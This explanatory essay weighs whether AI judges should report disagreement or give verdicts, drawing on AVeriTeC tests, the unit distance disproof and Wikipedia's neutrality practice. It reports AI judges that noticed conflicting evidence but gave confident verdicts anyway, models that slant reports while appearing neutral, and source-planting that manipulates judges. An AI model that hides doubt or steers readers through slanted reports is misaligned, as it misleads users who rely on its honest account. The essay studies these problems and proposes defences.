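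Some of these may not be mistakes. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, and many doctors might agree. AVeriTeC measured how well people agreed on the labels overall, but not on "conflicting" alone, and Xu did not complete a planned re-check.

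When Xu asked two of the judges separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, they answered yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side. They had detected the conflict but left it out of their verdicts. Xu suggests, but did not test, that training may reward a confident guess more than an admission of doubt. Having the judges break claims into parts reduced the problem, but partly because they then called some one-sided evidence conflicting, which is false balance. Developers who want judges to report disagreement honestly will need to do more than give them that option.

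### The unit distance conjecture

Opponents of reporting disagreement can also object that majorities are sometimes wrong. A recent case in mathematics shows what a reporting rule would have done.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does better:

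number of pairs = n^(1 + C ÷ log log n)

C is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was n^(4/3), up to a constant factor.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

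Mathematicians had expected the opposite. Nine months earlier, Pach, Raz and Solymosi (2025) wrote in *Erdős's unit distance problem and rigidity* that Erdős's bound "is conjectured to be optimal" and that the problem was still open. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) recall that "perhaps most experts" believed the conjecture. Other researchers had given it some support by showing that it holds for most other ways of measuring distance.

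A judge that reported published opinion on May 19 could accurately have written that the problem was open, that most experts who had given a view thought Erdős was right, and that nobody had proved it. A judge that turned the same opinion into a verdict would have wrongly answered that the conjecture was true. The report would have been better because it included the fact that nobody had proved the conjecture. A percentage alone would have left readers with nearly the same false belief as the verdict.

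The number of believers was also a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, had thought a little about the problem but never thought to look for a disproof. He had assumed a proof would come eventually, because mathematicians had already proved a related conjecture. Thomas Bloom thinks most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove Erdős right. Jacob Tsimerman looked briefly for a counterexample but made no progress. Like the nine AI judges, the mathematicians had fewer independent votes than their number suggests. A good report would therefore include why people hold a view and whether anyone has seriously tested it.

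Reporting that most experts believe a conjecture may even hold back research, because it gives researchers one more reason not to look for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a suitable group of experts could have found one in this case if they had set out to, but that they had no particular reason to try. By contrast, Arul Shankar notes that most of the AI's recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample. A developer may want a model to report the majority view to the public but ignore it when doing research.

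However, the case doesn't show that an AI judge should have given its own verdict. If a model had announced on May 19, without a proof, that the conjecture was false, it would have been right, but nobody would have had good reason to believe it. Wood points out that AI models have often claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong. People accepted this one because they could check it. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to examine the argument, quickly convinced himself that it was correct. OpenAI released the mathematicians' paper with its own announcement, whereas Messer-Kruse waited more than two years for Wikipedia to correct its article on the Haymarket trial.

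Checking the disproof no longer depends even on the nine mathematicians. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. It runs to 14,831 lines and takes two earlier theorems as given. The researchers compared these by hand with the published originals. A separate version of about 33,000 lines relies on the same two theorems. A sceptic has to trust Lean, those theorems, and the translation of the conjecture into Lean, but doesn't need to know how many experts agree.

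Reporting disagreement is a fallback for people who cannot check the answer, so a judge that has a proof or a decisive measurement should give the answer and show the check. After May 20, a judge that counted publications would have found decades of papers that described the conjecture as likely and two documents that described it as false. It would have been absurd to report that the conjecture's falsity was a minority view.

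### Moral majorities

Mathematicians who believed the conjecture changed their minds when they saw a proof that it was false. Moral questions have no such proofs, and a survey of opinion cannot replace one. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, a judge that described opinion accurately would have reported overwhelming support for it, even though slavery was wrong.

Defenders of reporting can reply that "80 percent think this is right" doesn't mean "this is right", and that a model's own verdict wouldn't make a moral view right either. Both points are true, but a percentage can still put pressure on a minority, because people often take their moral cues from those around them. Fisher and colleagues also argue that even declining to take a position favours the stronger side.

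A better reply is that the report should include each side's best argument. Stray and colleagues quote the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to meet opposing views in their most persuasive form. An opponent of slavery would have gained little from a judge that reported "5 percent disagree", but might have gained something if it had set out the 5 percent's best argument. On moral questions, the reasons matter more than the share of people who hold each view. Maximum equal approval suits this aim better than due weight does, because it gives a small side's approval as much influence as a large side's.

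This still leaves moral claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as that genocide is evil. Wikipedia's editors attribute even these to somebody. If an AI judge did the same when a user asked whether genocide is wrong, it would sound unsure. The judge could say that genocide is wrong without misrepresenting anyone's opinion, but its developer would then be accepting that it gives some moral verdicts.

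### Planted sources

If a judge counts publications, people can change its report by publishing more. Suppose 30 sources support view A and 10, or 25 percent, support view B. If someone who favours B then puts 50 new articles online, B has 60 of 90 sources, or 67 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the question. AI models make the articles easy to write, but a government with a large research institute, like Poland's, can do this without AI.

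A judge that gives verdicts isn't immune, because it may search the same websites and find the same articles. But a published counting rule does tell people exactly what they need to produce. Developers have several defences:

- **Counting evidence instead of articles.** If the 50 new articles all repeat one claim, they count as one source, and B's share rises only from 25 to 27 percent.
- **Comparing dates.** Fifty articles that appear in the same month, on websites with no earlier history, deserve suspicion. Wikipedia's editors use dates in a similar way to find circular citations.
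- **Fixing the list of sources beforehand.** New websites then have no effect until somebody has assessed them, though honest newcomers have to wait too.
- **Surveying a named group.** It is harder to create 50 economists with university posts than 50 articles about economics.

None of these methods works against a government or an industry that pays for real research over many years. That research may produce real evidence, which a judge then has to assess directly. Excluding sources also requires judging indirectly whether they are true, as it does on Wikipedia.

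### A view hidden in a report

A model that never gives an opinion can still steer people. It can report the views of economists or of the general public, whichever supports one side. It can put that side last or give it the better argument. Wikipedia's example of the United Nations and its 160 wars shows how much an editor can imply with one conjunction. A slanted report looks like plain information, so readers have less warning to be careful than when they read "I think the tax is a bad idea".

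TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes OpenAI's instructions for its models, which call for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". This is almost Wikipedia's wording. Anthropic has trained its models to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where "reasonable people can disagree". In both cases the model has to decide which viewpoints are significant, which sources are reliable or which disagreements are reasonable, and its own views can influence those decisions.

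Fisher and colleagues propose "output transparency", under which a model labels a slanted answer with a bias score or an explanation of its leaning. They warn that asking a model to analyse its own bias might increase it, and that a label doesn't make the slanted content harmless. A developer can do more by deciding in advance which group's views the model reports for each type of question, so that the model can't pick a group to suit an answer. Outsiders can then check the model's figures for how many people in that group hold each view against a survey, which they can't do with a model's private opinion. Hidden bias is therefore a reason to test reports rather than replace them with verdicts.

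### What Wikipedia has and an AI judge may lack

People can correct Wikipedia's reports of disagreement because drafts are public, sources are named, articles attract people who object, and editors have time to revise. An AI judge that copied only the neutral tone would have none of these safeguards.

A developer can simply require an AI judge to cite a source for every view it reports and a survey for every percentage. Somebody must also check that the sources support the report, since Wikipedia's citations often don't support the text they are attached to.

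Public drafts are feasible for some judges. Xu published the prompts and the models' raw outputs, and a developer could do the same for a judge that filters content or ranks chatbots. Users don't want strangers to read their private conversations, so for those a developer could instead publish the judge's standing reports on common questions, with dates and earlier versions, and have the judge use them in conversation.

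Objectors are harder to replace. A developer could have other AI models object. In CodeVisionary, a system that He and colleagues tested, several AI agents each write a report with a score and then negotiate towards a consensus. The negotiation removes the disagreement that a report is supposed to show, so a developer would need to keep the separate reports. And if the agents share an error, none of them will notice it. Wikipedia's objectors are useful because they know different books and care about the outcome. A developer could pay people from opposing sides to challenge the standing reports, but those people would need the power to get a report changed. Readers of Grokipedia could send in corrections for months without any effect.

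How much time an AI judge has to correct its errors depends partly on its design. An AI judge answers in seconds, and a user who reads a wrong answer may never see the correction. If the judge instead maintained standing reports, they could improve over months, as Wikipedia articles do. Verdicts used in training are harder to correct, because once a model has learned from thousands of them, nobody can simply undo the effect of a single wrong one.

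### Mixed rules

Few people propose that an AI judge should report opinion on everything. The existing proposals cover different kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | State it plainly | Wikipedia's neutrality policy |
| Disputed fact | Attribute each view to those who hold it | Wikipedia's neutrality policy |
| Disputed fact with a body of evidence | Choose "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence" | AVeriTeC, as tested by Xu |
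| Value question | Give the answer that both sides approve of equally | Stray and colleagues |
| Political question | Follow a decision tree to a balanced overview or a partial answer | Fisher and colleagues |
| Ambiguous rating task | Let raters choose "maybe" or mark every reasonable option | Guerdan and colleagues |

Wikipedia's rule and AVeriTeC's labels both handle disputed facts, but for different users. Attribution shows a reader who believes what, while a label such as "conflicting" is short enough for software to act on. A judge could give both. For values, equal approval has the advantage that developers can test it, while the decision tree is easier to inspect because anyone can follow its branches. When a balanced overview isn't feasible, the tree ranks a partial answer above a refusal. For example, a model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might only explain which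 ages the schools serve, which is neutral but nearly useless.

When a question mixes facts and values, a judge can answer the parts separately. On the minimum wage, it could explain why economists disagree about job losses, and add that the case for an increase is stronger if the user cares most about the lowest-paid workers who keep their jobs. This helps the user decide without choosing their values for them.

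All these rules require someone to sort the questions, and people also disagree about how to sort them. Fisher and colleagues admit that their tree works for "Where can I vote?" but has trouble with whether human activity causes climate change, which scientists treat as a settled fact and some voters treat as a political question. A judge that follows those voters creates false balance, but one that treats an unsettled question, such as the Gaza genocide dispute, as settled presents a verdict as fact. Sanger's complaint about Wikipedia's choice of sources would apply here too, because whoever sorts the questions decides some of them in the process.

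A developer has to decide which questions count as settled, but can make the sorting public and test it. Several people with different politics could sort the same few hundred questions, using written criteria such as whether a proof exists, whether specialists still publish evidence on both sides, and whether people would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. The judge can then apply the rule for that kind of question when the sorters agree. When they don't, it can tell the user that people disagree about whether the question is settled, and give the evidence each side relies on.
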